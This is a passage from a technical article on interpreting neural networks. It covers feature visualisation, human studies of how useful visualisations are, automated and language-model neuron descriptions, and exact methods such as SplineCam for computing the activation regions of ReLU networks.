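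The program then treats each table as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It subtracts the sum of these similarities from the target, so the images can score well only by activating the unit through different combinations of channels.

The diversity term can change what a unit appears to respond to. A single generated image for one GoogLeNet unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur texture. Images from the dataset broadly supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. However, the term can also add irrelevant details, including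 eyes, because it favours images that differ from each other.

Another GoogLeNet unit responded to cats' faces, foxes' faces and car bodies. Researchers call units like this polysemantic. Ordinary gradient ascent produces a single image, which would normally show only one of these subjects or a blend of them.

In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) showed this variety more exactly by drawing a unit's true weights in several activation regions. A program can find these by leaving out every unit that is off and computing the expanded weights. For c, the weights are (1, 1) at the point (1, 1), (1, 0) at (2, −3) and (0, 1) at (−5, 2). Together, they show that either input can drive c alone.

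Montúfar and colleagues applied this to a network trained to recognise facial expressions, with hidden layers of 1,000, 1,000 and 100 units. They sampled 20 units from each later hidden layer. For each unit, they computed the weights at every training image that turned it on, grouped these weights into four clusters and drew a typical example of each cluster. They displayed the four units in each layer whose examples differed most, so the pictures don't show how varied a typical unit is.

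They also built a counterpart to the three inputs that give c a response of 1. For one unit in the third hidden layer, they took three training images with responses close to 2.5 and adjusted each along its own weights until the response was exactly 2.5. All three faces had wide-open mouths and open eyes but differed in other features, such as the eyebrows. Those features can vary without changing the unit's response, at least in those combinations. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a Stanford project page, pursued the same idea by showing a unit's best input alongside its invariant directions, along which the input can change with little effect on the response.

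### Do the images help people predict a unit's responses?

A generated image can look meaningful without giving the viewer any useful information. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people some reference images that activated a GoogLeNet unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs activated it more. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

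Ten participants were right 82% of the time with images generated by Olah and colleagues' method and 92% of the time with photographs from a dataset. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results, and experts did no better than others. When people saw only one strongly activating image, as in many publications, accuracy fell to 65% for a generated image and 73% for a photograph. Units that looked especially clear to researchers were not significantly easier than random ones.

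Olah and colleagues argued that generated images separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it, but these results do not directly address that argument. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether people could predict the effect of changing an image. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covering a different place. The square reduced the response as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. People had to choose the copy with the higher response. The main experiment used 50 crowd workers for each type of reference image.

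| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Generated images | 67% |
| Alternatives, including photographs | 66% to 67% |

One alternative was a set of photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. People did no better with generated images than with any of the alternatives, so this experiment doesn't support the claim that generated images are better at revealing causes. Even without reference images, people beat chance, probably because a square over the main object is more likely to reduce a response than one over the background. Reference images added only about seven percentage points.

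Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, reused the original task to test whether larger or newer networks had clearer units. They collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine networks, and about 76,000 responses passed their quality checks. People scored around 80% with photographs for all nine networks. Neither more parameters nor more training data helped, and the newest designs did worse than GoogLeNet, from 2014. People scored higher with photographs than with generated images in every network tested with both. Generated images were clearer for a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, but photographs were still much better.

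These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which one new photograph is among the most activating in the dataset and the other is among the least. For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also drew the new photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, which is still very high. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references, and fell almost to chance with generated images. People who can recognise the images that most activate a unit may therefore have little idea of how it responds to the rest. In the example network, somebody who had seen only (3, 3) and (−3, −3) could easily choose between two similar extremes, but could not say how c responds at (2, −3).

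People can also sometimes do the task by elimination, without knowing what the unit prefers, because the weakly activating references show what it does not respond to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit's preferences. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

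In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is about 26 above its own, so ViT-B/32 now ranks higher. Elimination affects comparisons between networks more than it affects the main finding about generated images, because people could use it with either kind of reference.

### Replacing the people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look.

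For each of the two new photographs, their program computes the average similarity to the strongly activating references minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result Δ₊ for the correct photograph and Δ₋ for the other. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ is the sigmoid function and α = 0.16 is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. Averaged over 20 trials, this gives the unit's score.

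The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80 for individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow, and 0.98 for whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also used the score to select the clearest and least clear units in two networks, then tested those units with 236 new people, whose results matched the predictions. They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that networks with higher classification accuracy tended to have less clear units. The same trade-off appeared as individual networks trained.

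The score predicts success at the two-choice task, but its formula includes the weakly activating images, so it also reflects success by elimination. A high score therefore doesn't prove that somebody could describe the unit correctly. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) splits interpretability into separate measures and compares them with human judgements in user studies. "Clarity" measures how obvious the common theme of a set of examples is, and "polysemanticity" measures whether the examples have several distinct meanings. Vision transformers and the smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually did worse on these measures. This partly conflicts with the trend across the 835 networks, so the relation between accuracy and clarity seems to depend on the networks and the measure.

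### Does the network process generated images like real ones?

People may find generated images less helpful because the network itself treats them differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked this in GoogLeNet. They used output units because their meaning is known: the "cat" unit should respond to cats. For each class, they compared the activity of every layer for three pairs of images:

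- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- a photograph and a generated image of the same class

They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high if the same units are relatively active for both images. They then rescaled the correlation so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two photographs of different classes scored 0.

Generated images scored about 0 for similarity in the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third. Where the score was about 0, the layers responded to a generated cat and a photograph of a cat about as differently as they would to photographs of a cat and a pizza. Some difference in the early layers is unsurprising because generated images have unusual colours and textures. But the gap extended into middle layers whose units are supposed to detect parts of objects, which are the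 layers researchers most often use generated images to explain. The test covered one network and one method of generation. Newer methods, such as *VITAL*'s matching of internal responses, are designed to reduce this gap.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images. They therefore advise against relying on visualisations to audit a network that somebody else trained.

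Even a perfect search for a unit's maximum does not determine how the unit responds to other inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ range from −3 to 3. Unit c has its highest response, 5, at (3, 3) and responds with 0 at (−3, −3). A first-layer unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) has the same values at those two points, but at (3, −3) it gives 0 while c gives 2. Geirhos and colleagues proved more generally that knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum, and the values there, does not guarantee a better prediction elsewhere than the midpoint of those two values. This holds even if the function is known to be a neural network, to be made of affine pieces, or to be a single affine function with more than one input.

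This result concerns the worst case, so a preferred image can still be a useful hint when combined with other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using generated images to suggest ideas but not to confirm them.

### Features in place of units

The unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars suggests that single units may be the wrong things to study. Suppose one unit responds to cats and cars, and another to cats and ships. Neither has a clear meaning, but when both are on, the image probably shows a cat. The combination corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's outputs, and a network can have many more directions than units. Olah and colleagues found that even random directions often had recognisable preferred images, although less often than single units did.

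Many recent studies look for better directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature, and its response is the amount of that direction in the sum. They can rank images by that response or maximise it, as with a unit. Colin and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each of six vision transformers. For five of the transformers, the dictionary had 7,680 features, and the autoencoder could use at most 38 of them for each image patch.

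They also replaced the two-choice task with two tests. Participants saw a generated image for a feature, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature responded. In one test, they clicked where the feature should respond in a new photograph. A click on the strongest point of the heatmap scored 100, and a click on a point with average activity scored 50, the chance level. In the other test, participants described the feature in words, and a language program measured how closely different people's descriptions agreed. The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

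| Network | Training | Location score | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

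The features of all four general-purpose networks were less clear than those of ViT-B, a network of the same size trained only to classify labelled images. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they showed. An observer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have understood a feature.

Networks whose features responded in small, well-defined areas had better scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for location. Part of this correlation may come from the method, because Colin and colleagues used the same heatmaps to measure the size of the areas and the quality of the clicks. But scoring the clicks with a different kind of heatmap left the networks in roughly the same order. In the 2023 data, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well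 people understood the unit. The two results are compatible because Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units, while Colin and colleagues compared averages over whole networks.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between clarity and performance on standard vision tasks, and concluded that the two were largely independent. With only six networks, the result is weak evidence for independence. For image classification, the correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60, which would be substantial if they held for more networks, and were in the same direction as the trend across the 835 networks.

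### Text instead of images

In a language model, a unit's preferred inputs are passages of text. Gradient ascent is hard to use here because text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words). The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a small change to that list usually produces one that matches no token. Researchers therefore mainly rank existing text. They run the model on a large collection, record the unit's response at every token, and display the passages with the highest responses, shading each token by its response.

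A language model can then summarise the passages. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of units in GPT-2 XL, an older model:

1. GPT-4 reads some of the unit's top passages, with the responses, and writes a short description.
2. GPT-4 reads only the description and another set of passages, and predicts the unit's response at each token.
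3. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

The method works for any kind of input. Suppose the description of unit c is "responds when x₁ is positive". The predictions for the four inputs in the tiny dataset are then 1, 1, 1 and 0, while the actual responses are 1, 1, 0 and 0.2. The correlation is 0.44, so the description captures some of the unit's behaviour but misses a lot.

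Bills and colleagues produced descriptions for all 307,200 units they considered in GPT-2 XL, but only a little over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more. A low score can mean that the description is bad, that the unit has no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 is bad at predicting the unit's activity from the description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) found high error rates even among the descriptions that had scored best.

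A description can also be accurate for one collection of text and wrong for another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ranked sentences from several datasets by the response of the same unit in BERT, an earlier language model. The top sentences within a dataset often had an obvious theme, but the theme changed from one dataset to the next, partly because each dataset covered only a narrow part of the sentences possible in English.

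The example network can produce the same illusion. In a dataset where x₂ is never positive, c's response is exactly max(0, x₁ − 1), so the description "responds when x₁ is greater than 1" fits every input. The same description is wrong whenever c responds in a dataset where x₁ is never positive. More examples from the first dataset would only make the wrong description look more certain. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found the illusion in combinations of units, so descriptions of features still need to be checked on several kinds of text.

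## Computing the partition of the input space

A unit's boundary marks where it begins to respond, whereas its preferred inputs show only where it responds most strongly. A picture of every unit's boundary shows the whole partition of the input space into activation regions.

### Hyperplane diagrams

Hyperplane diagrams, one of the techniques in Craven and Shavlik's survey, cover only the first layer. With two inputs, a first-layer unit's boundary crosses the horizontal axis at −b/w₁ and the vertical axis at −b/w₂. A small arrow can mark the side where the unit is on. Gunay (2000), in *Representing the Input Space Superimposed at the Output Units*, suggested overlaying the lines of all the hidden units to see how they jointly separate the inputs.

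For the example network, the diagram consists of the two axes, with a's arrow pointing right and b's pointing up. Unit c does not appear, because its line, a + b = 1, is not in the plane of x₁ and x₂.

For a sigmoid unit, the diagram does not show how sharply the output changes at the line. The output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 across a band whose width is 4.4 divided by the length of the weight arrow. A unit with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1 has a band 3.1 wide. Multiplying the weights and bias by 10 leaves the line in place and narrows the band to 0.31.

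In *Case studies in the use of a hyperplane animator*, Pratt and Nicodemus (1994) used a program that showed the lines moving during training. They thought a picture was often better for forming hypotheses than measurements of errors and weights. They recommended watching networks with two inputs to get ideas for new training methods, then testing the methods on problems with more inputs. Their animations led to new algorithms for removing unnecessary parts of a network, transferring what one network has learned to another, and training on positive examples only.

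### Why deeper boundaries bend

Darlow and Storkey (2018), in *GINN*, drew the boundaries of deeper units too. Their network takes a pixel's two coordinates as input and predicts whether that pixel is black or white in a picture of a bottle with a diamond in the middle. It has three hidden layers of 16 ReLU units. The first layer's boundaries run straight across the picture. The second layer's boundaries bend where they cross those of the first, and the third layer's bend where they cross those of either earlier layer.

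To see why, suppose a deeper unit has pre-activation g(x) on the side where an earlier unit is off. On the other side, the earlier unit passes on its own pre-activation, w·x + β, where w·x is short for the weighted sum of the inputs. If the weight between the two units is v, the deeper unit's pre-activation there is

g(x) + v(w·x + β)

On the earlier unit's boundary, w·x + β is zero, so the two formulas agree and the deeper boundary continues without a gap. But it changes direction, because the vector perpendicular to it gains v times w. For unit c, this vector is (0, 1) to the left of the vertical axis, where only b is on. To the right, a adds (1, 0), giving (1, 1), so c's boundary turns by 45 degrees at (0, 1). It would stay straight only if the weight from a to c were zero.

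Darlow and Storkey noticed that the green lines bend at blue ones even though the third layer receives no direct input from the first. The lines bend because the third layer takes its input from the second, whose outputs change slope wherever a first-layer unit switches on or off.

After several bends, a boundary can close into a loop. For example, the outputs of the four first-layer units max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂) add up to |x₁| + |x₂|. A second-layer unit that subtracts this sum from 1 has a diamond-shaped boundary with corners on the axes, and is on only inside the diamond. A boundary can also have separate pieces. If a unit's pre-activation is |x₁| − 1, its boundary consists of the lines x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1.

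Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, illustrate a network with three first-layer units and one second-layer unit. The first-layer units' boundaries are three straight lines that form seven regions. The second-layer unit's boundary is a closed loop of six segments around the central region. It cuts each of the other six regions in two, making 13 regions in all.

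GINN also showed how the boundaries moved during training. At first, the blue lines mostly shifted without turning, which means the biases were changing faster than the weights' directions. Later, many boundaries settled near the corners of the bottle. Two third-layer units ended up with almost the same boundary, and another unit's boundary kept jumping between two positions without affecting the network's error. One of the four training runs failed to reproduce the diamond. That run's boundaries had less of the picture's left-right symmetry than those of a successful run, but Darlow and Storkey could not say whether this caused the failure.

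### Splitting the space layer by layer

A bent boundary consists of straight pieces, so a program can compute it exactly. The program goes through the layers in order and, for each region found so far, stores the affine map Ax + d from the network's inputs to the latest layer's outputs.

1. Start with the whole input space as one region. Set A to the identity matrix and d to zero, so that the map returns the inputs unchanged.
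2. Take each unit of the next layer, with weights w and bias β, and put the region's map into its pre-activation. The unit's boundary in this region is where w·(Ax + d) + β = 0.
3. Keep only the part of this hyperplane inside the region, and split the region along all such parts.
4. Update the map in each new piece. If the layer has weight matrix W and biases b, the new A is QWA and the new d is Q(Wd + b). Here Q is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on in that piece and a 0 for each unit that is off.
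5. Repeat from the second step until no hidden layers remain.

Humayun and colleagues call the second step back-projection, because it carries a boundary from a layer's input space back to the network's input space. The procedure also works for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. That constant replaces the zeros in Q.

In the example network, the first layer's boundaries split the plane into four quadrants. The biases of a and b are zero, so d is zero everywhere. In the upper right quadrant, A has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first row becomes (0, 0) where a is off, and the second does where b is off.

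Unit c has weights (1, 1) and bias −1, so its back-projected boundary is where the sum of A's two rows, times x, equals 1. This gives the three pieces found earlier: x₁ + x₂ = 1 in the upper right quadrant, x₁ = 1 in the lower right and x₂ = 1 in the upper left. Each piece splits its quadrant in two, and the lower left quadrant stays whole, which makes seven regions.

| Pattern (a, b, c) | Region | Output o |
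|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0, 1 | x₁ > 1, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − 1.5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 < x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 0 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1, 1 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 1 | x₂ − 1.5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | x₁ ≤ 0, 0 < x₂ ≤ 1 | −0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | −0.5 |

The third step matters because the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 extends beyond the upper right quadrant, but the map that produced it applies only inside that quadrant. A back-projected line can also miss its region completely. This would happen to the line for the upper right quadrant if c's bias were +1.

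The four regions where c is off have the same output, so they form a single linear region. Treating the output as one more unit and back-projecting it in the same way gives the decision boundary.

### How SplineCam works

SplineCam, a program by Humayun and colleagues, carries out this procedure in a polygonal window on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. Every point in the slice has the form p + su + tv, where p is a point in the input space, u and v are two directions, and s and t are the coordinates in the picture. Only the first step differs, because A has u and v as its columns and d is p. Each boundary becomes a set of straight segments in the picture, even if the network has thousands of inputs.

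Finding the lines is simple algebra, but the program also has to work out which polygons they enclose. For each region and the lines that cross it, SplineCam does the following:

1. It computes every point where two lines cross or a line meets the region's border.
2. It sorts the points along each line and joins neighbours, which gives a graph of nodes and edges.
3. It takes an edge on the border and looks for the shortest path between its two ends that does not use the edge itself. It does so by breadth-first search, which tries the nodes one step away, then those two steps away, and so on. The path and the edge together enclose a new region.
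4. It starts again from each inner edge of the new region, in the opposite direction, to find the region on the other side. Inner edges can serve twice and border edges only once.
5. It runs the centre of each new region through the layers processed so far to see which units are on, computes the region's affine map and back-projects the next layer's boundaries.

Suppose the window for the example network runs from −3 to 3 in both directions. The boundaries of a and b give a graph with nine nodes and twelve edges. If the search starts with the edge from (−3, −3) to (0, −3), the shortest path back to (−3, −3) goes through (0, 0) and (−3, 0), which encloses the lower left quadrant. The search then crosses that quadrant's two inner edges into the neighbouring quadrants. After the search has found all four quadrants, c's boundary splits three of them.

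The seven final regions are a triangle, a pentagon and five quadrilaterals, so they average exactly four sides. Humayun and colleagues also found an average of four in the networks they compared. A theorem of Gaines and Bi explains why the average stays low. In a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs, the average number of neighbours per region is at most 2d for almost all weights, and it approaches 2d as the network grows. A slice turns the network into one with two inputs, s and t, so its regions have at most four neighbours on average. In the example, the average is only 2.6 neighbours, because sides on the edge of the window have no neighbour behind them. Since most polygons have few sides, each search is short.

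The total computing time depends mainly on how many regions there are. A thousand lines can cut a plane into at most 500,501 regions. In a test with an untrained one-layer network of 1,000 units and 8,002 inputs, the window contained 132,569 regions, and SplineCam took 134 seconds to find them. Each region takes much longer to find in deeper networks. In VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network with 138 million parameters, SplineCam took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions, roughly 400 times as long per region. The time per region was between these two for a five-layer convolutional network, where SplineCam found 82,817 regions in one slice in 7.5 minutes.

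SplineCam treats each convolutional layer as one huge matrix. To save memory, it stores only the nonzero entries and fetches rows as needed. Most of the calculations need double-precision numbers (about 16 significant digits), which also take more memory. Graphics processors can do the algebra in parallel, but each polygon search runs on a single processor thread, so large jobs need many threads. Humayun and colleagues used a machine with eight graphics processors.

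The results are exact apart from rounding errors, provided the program has reproduced the network correctly. SplineCam includes a test that runs random inputs through both the original network and the matrix version and checks that the outputs match. Another simple check is whether the areas of the regions add up to the area of the window.

### Comparing networks

Humayun and colleagues compared fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The table gives the results for one slice per dataset.

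| Network | Dataset | Parameters | Regions | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 44,860 | 318 | 0.000314 |
| Convolutional | MNIST | 39,780 | 8,814 | 0.0000113 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 44,860 | 1,364 | 0.000499 |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 39,780 | 28,222 | 0.0000354 |

The convolutional networks had fewer parameters than the fully connected network but more than 20 times as many regions. Humayun and colleagues attribute this to weight sharing in convolutional layers, which allows a few parameters to divide the input space many times. Weight sharing also means that the comparison does not control for the number of units. The fully connected network's parameter count is consistent with three hidden layers of 50 units, or 150 in total. A convolutional layer can have hundreds of units for a single kernel, so the difference in regions may come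 largely from the number of units.

For MNIST, multiplying the number of regions by the average area gives 0.1 for both networks, as it should if the window is the same. For Fashion-MNIST, it gives 0.68 for the fully connected network and 1.00 for the convolutional one. Either the windows were different or one of the figures is wrong, but this discrepancy is too small to explain the difference in the number of regions between the two networks.

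Humayun and colleagues also tested the effect of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. They trained VGG16 and the smaller VGG11 with and without augmentation on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, then computed slices around 90 test images. In VGG11, augmentation made the regions around these images clearly smaller and more numerous. In VGG16, the regions were denser overall, but augmentation changed them less.

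Humayun and colleagues take the denser partition in VGG11 as a sign that the network will do better on new images, but their results do not establish this. With augmentation, VGG16 had the denser partition, yet both networks had about 51% accuracy.

For simplicity, Humayun and colleagues changed the standard VGG design in both networks, replacing the first max-pooling layer with average pooling and the later ones with convolutions that use larger strides. SplineCam can handle max-pooling in principle. Max-pooling adds boundaries because a unit that outputs the larger of u₁ and u₂ changes from one affine function to another where u₁ = u₂, and a unit that pools four values has six such pairs. Average pooling is affine and adds none, so these pictures do not show how a VGG network with max-pooling would divide the same slice.

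The partition also depends on the task and the stage of training. Humayun and colleagues trained two networks with the same design, each to compute the distance from any point in a picture to the edge of a different shape. The network trained on the more complicated shape formed many more regions. In an eight-layer convolutional network for small photographs, the regions near both training and test images shrank during training, while those at random points in the input space stayed larger.

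*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) uses SplineCam to compare networks trained with and without labels, taking slices of the input space through three MNIST digits from different classes. A classifier trained on labels had 12,817 regions and 88.0% accuracy. SimCLR, which learns without labels to recognise altered copies of the same image, had 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy. Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised methods need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy.

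Their other results make this less clear. MoCo, another self-supervised method, had 8,731 regions but only 66.4% accuracy. Triplet loss, which uses labels, had fewer regions (7,365) but 85.3% accuracy. The number of regions in a slice is therefore a poor guide to accuracy when the training methods differ.

### What a slice leaves out

A slice shows only the regions it passes through. In the example network, the one-dimensional slice x₂ = −1 crosses a's boundary at x₁ = 0 and c's at x₁ = 1, so it passes through only three of the seven regions. Unit b is off along the whole line, so its boundary doesn't appear in the slice, although b is on elsewhere in the plane.

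Boundaries can also be missing because the window is too small. Humayun and colleagues trained a network with five layers of ten ReLU units to reproduce a picture. All ten first-layer boundaries crossed the picture, but only four of the ten in the last layer did. Each of the other six units was either always on or always off across the picture. These missing boundaries are informative because the picture covers every input the network will receive. In a slice through image space, however, a missing boundary may simply lie in a direction the slice doesn't cover.

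Distances in a slice are also misleading. The nearest boundary to an image usually lies off the plane, and a boundary that does cross the plane looks farther away than it is. For a randomly oriented plane in the 784 dimensions of MNIST, only about √(2/784), or 5%, of the length of a unit's weight vector lies in the plane, so a first-layer boundary typically appears about 20 times as far from the image as it is. Someone who judged an image's safety margin by the empty area around it would greatly overestimate the margin.

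Each polygon is also only a cross-section of a region, so a region that looks tiny may extend a long way outside the plane. Regions in a slice have at most four neighbours on average, while Gaines and Bi's limit for the full MNIST space is 1,568.

Humayun and colleagues tested whether the choice of slice affects the average area of the regions. They computed 20 randomly oriented slices of VGG11's input space around each of five Tiny ImageNet training images. The standard deviation of the average area across slices was 13 to 30 times smaller than that of the individual areas within a slice. They suggest that one slice may therefore be enough. However, an average over hundreds of regions would normally vary much less than the individual areas. A better test would compare the variation between slices with the average area itself. Even if the average were stable, two slices could look different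 or cut different units' boundaries.

### Sampling on a grid

A simpler way to draw the partition is to run the network on a grid of points, record each point's activation pattern and give every pattern its own colour. Muthivhi and van Zyl did this for a dataset with two inputs, and describe the result as an approximation. The method needs no geometry and little code, and it can also show the on and off states of units with any activation function.

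Each activation pattern belongs to exactly one region, so every pattern found on the grid corresponds to a real region, but the grid can miss thin or small ones. In the example network, a grid of whole numbers from −2 to 2 finds six of the seven regions. It misses the triangle between the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1), because no grid point with two positive coordinates has a sum of 1 or less. Halving the spacing adds the point (0.5, 0.5), which reveals the triangle but not its shape.

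A finer grid misses fewer regions, but without an exact method it is hard to know when the grid is fine enough. Doubling the resolution in both directions and counting the patterns again gives some indication. If the count keeps rising, the grid is still missing regions.

### Walking from region to region

SplineCam's exact pictures depend on working in a plane, where regions are polygons. To find regions in the full input space, a program can walk from each region to its neighbours instead. *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) sets out such a method:

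1. Pick any input, compute its activation pattern and put the pattern on a list.
2. Take a pattern from the list and find the sides of its region.
3. For each side, flip the entry of the unit whose boundary forms it. This gives the neighbour's pattern, which goes on the list if it is new.
4. Repeat until the program has processed every pattern on the list.

The second step takes most of the computation. A region has one linear inequality for each unit, but many follow from the others and don't form a side of the region. A program can test each inequality with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear function under linear constraints.

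Suppose the walk through the example network starts in the triangle, which has the pattern (1, 1, 0). All three of its inequalities form sides, so flipping each entry gives (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The neighbours of these three regions supply the remaining patterns, (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The program also tests flipping c in the region (0, 0, 0), but c's pre-activation is always −1 there, so c's inequality forms no side. The program therefore rejects (0, 0, 1), the only one of the eight patterns that never occurs.

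Flipping one entry is enough only if each side belongs to a single unit. In the network that computes |x₁| as max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁), both units switch at zero, so the pattern changes from 0, 1 to 1, 0. A walk that flips one entry at a time would not go directly from one region to the other. Gaines and Bi's assumptions exclude such coincidences, which almost never arise from random weights but are easy to create by hand.

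The walk must visit every region that exists, though it can skip patterns that no input produces. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the walk reaches every region in a network with one hidden layer, but notes that covering the whole space is impractical with many units. Most uses need only a small area around a given input. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) recommends exploring only the regions that a system can reach in practice, since many others contain only inputs far outside its normal operating range.

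*Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) instead processes the network layer by layer and divides the regions among many processors. Its running time is proportional to the number of regions, and the paper found parallel processing essential for anything beyond toy problems. Adding processors does not solve the underlying difficulty that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

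The choice of method depends mostly on the number of inputs. With two inputs, an exact computation can show the entire partition in a chosen window, and a grid is good enough for a quick look. With a few more inputs and a small network, a walk can list every region, although nobody can draw the result directly. For images, the practical options are to compute an exact slice or to walk through the regions around one input.

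### Smooth activation functions

None of the exact methods works for a network with sigmoid, tanh or SiLU units. The slope of these functions changes continuously, so the network normally has no region in which its output is one affine function. Darlow and Storkey say the early use of sigmoids made networks harder to visualise, because their smooth surfaces are difficult to break into parts.

In a network of sigmoid units, the flat boundaries of the first-layer units divide the input space into cells. Dartmouth's *neural network pictures* calls such a unit a "soft indicator" of which side of its line an input lies on. The signs of the first-layer pre-activations are constant within each cell, but the network's behaviour varies. The boundaries of deeper units are generally curved, so a program has to trace them approximately, for example on a grid.

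One way to recover exact regions is to replace every sigmoid in the network with a threshold, so that each unit outputs only 0 or 1. Melnik developed an algorithm that extracts exact, flat-sided decision regions from networks of such units. The replacement removes the gradual change near each boundary, so the altered network may classify some inputs differently.

A function with several straight pieces matches the sigmoid more closely. Huchette and colleagues list the hard sigmoid, which is 0 below −½, u + ½ from −½ to ½, and 1 above ½. Applied to u/4, it has the same slope as the ordinary sigmoid at zero and never differs from it by more than 0.12. Its two corners give each first-layer unit two parallel boundaries, and the unit's output changes gradually between them. More pieces improve the match but create more boundaries and regions.

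The timing of the replacement also matters. To study networks that first convert each input coordinate into sines and cosines, Humayun and colleagues replaced each wave with five straight pieces per period before training. This had a negligible effect on performance, and SplineCam's picture was exact for the trained network. Someone who replaces the activation functions after training gets an exact picture of a different network, and should check how far the two networks' outputs differ.

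Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, mention another approach, which extends results about ReLU networks to some smooth functions by treating the regions probabilistically. For example, SiLU, which is u multiplied by the sigmoid of u, is the average output of a unit that outputs u with probability sigmoid(u) and zero otherwise. At u = 2 this probability is 0.88, so the average output is 1.76. At u = −5 it is below 0.01, so the unit almost always outputs zero.

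An input then belongs to several regions with different probabilities, and a picture can use gradual shading instead of sharp lines. Far from the boundaries, the picture looks much like that of a ReLU network. This approach is not enough for transformers, because their attention heads multiply together numbers that each depend on the input. Even a transformer with ReLU units is therefore not affine within each activation region, although the ordinary layers between its attention heads have exact partitions of their own input spaces.

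## Counting and measuring regions when they cannot all be drawn

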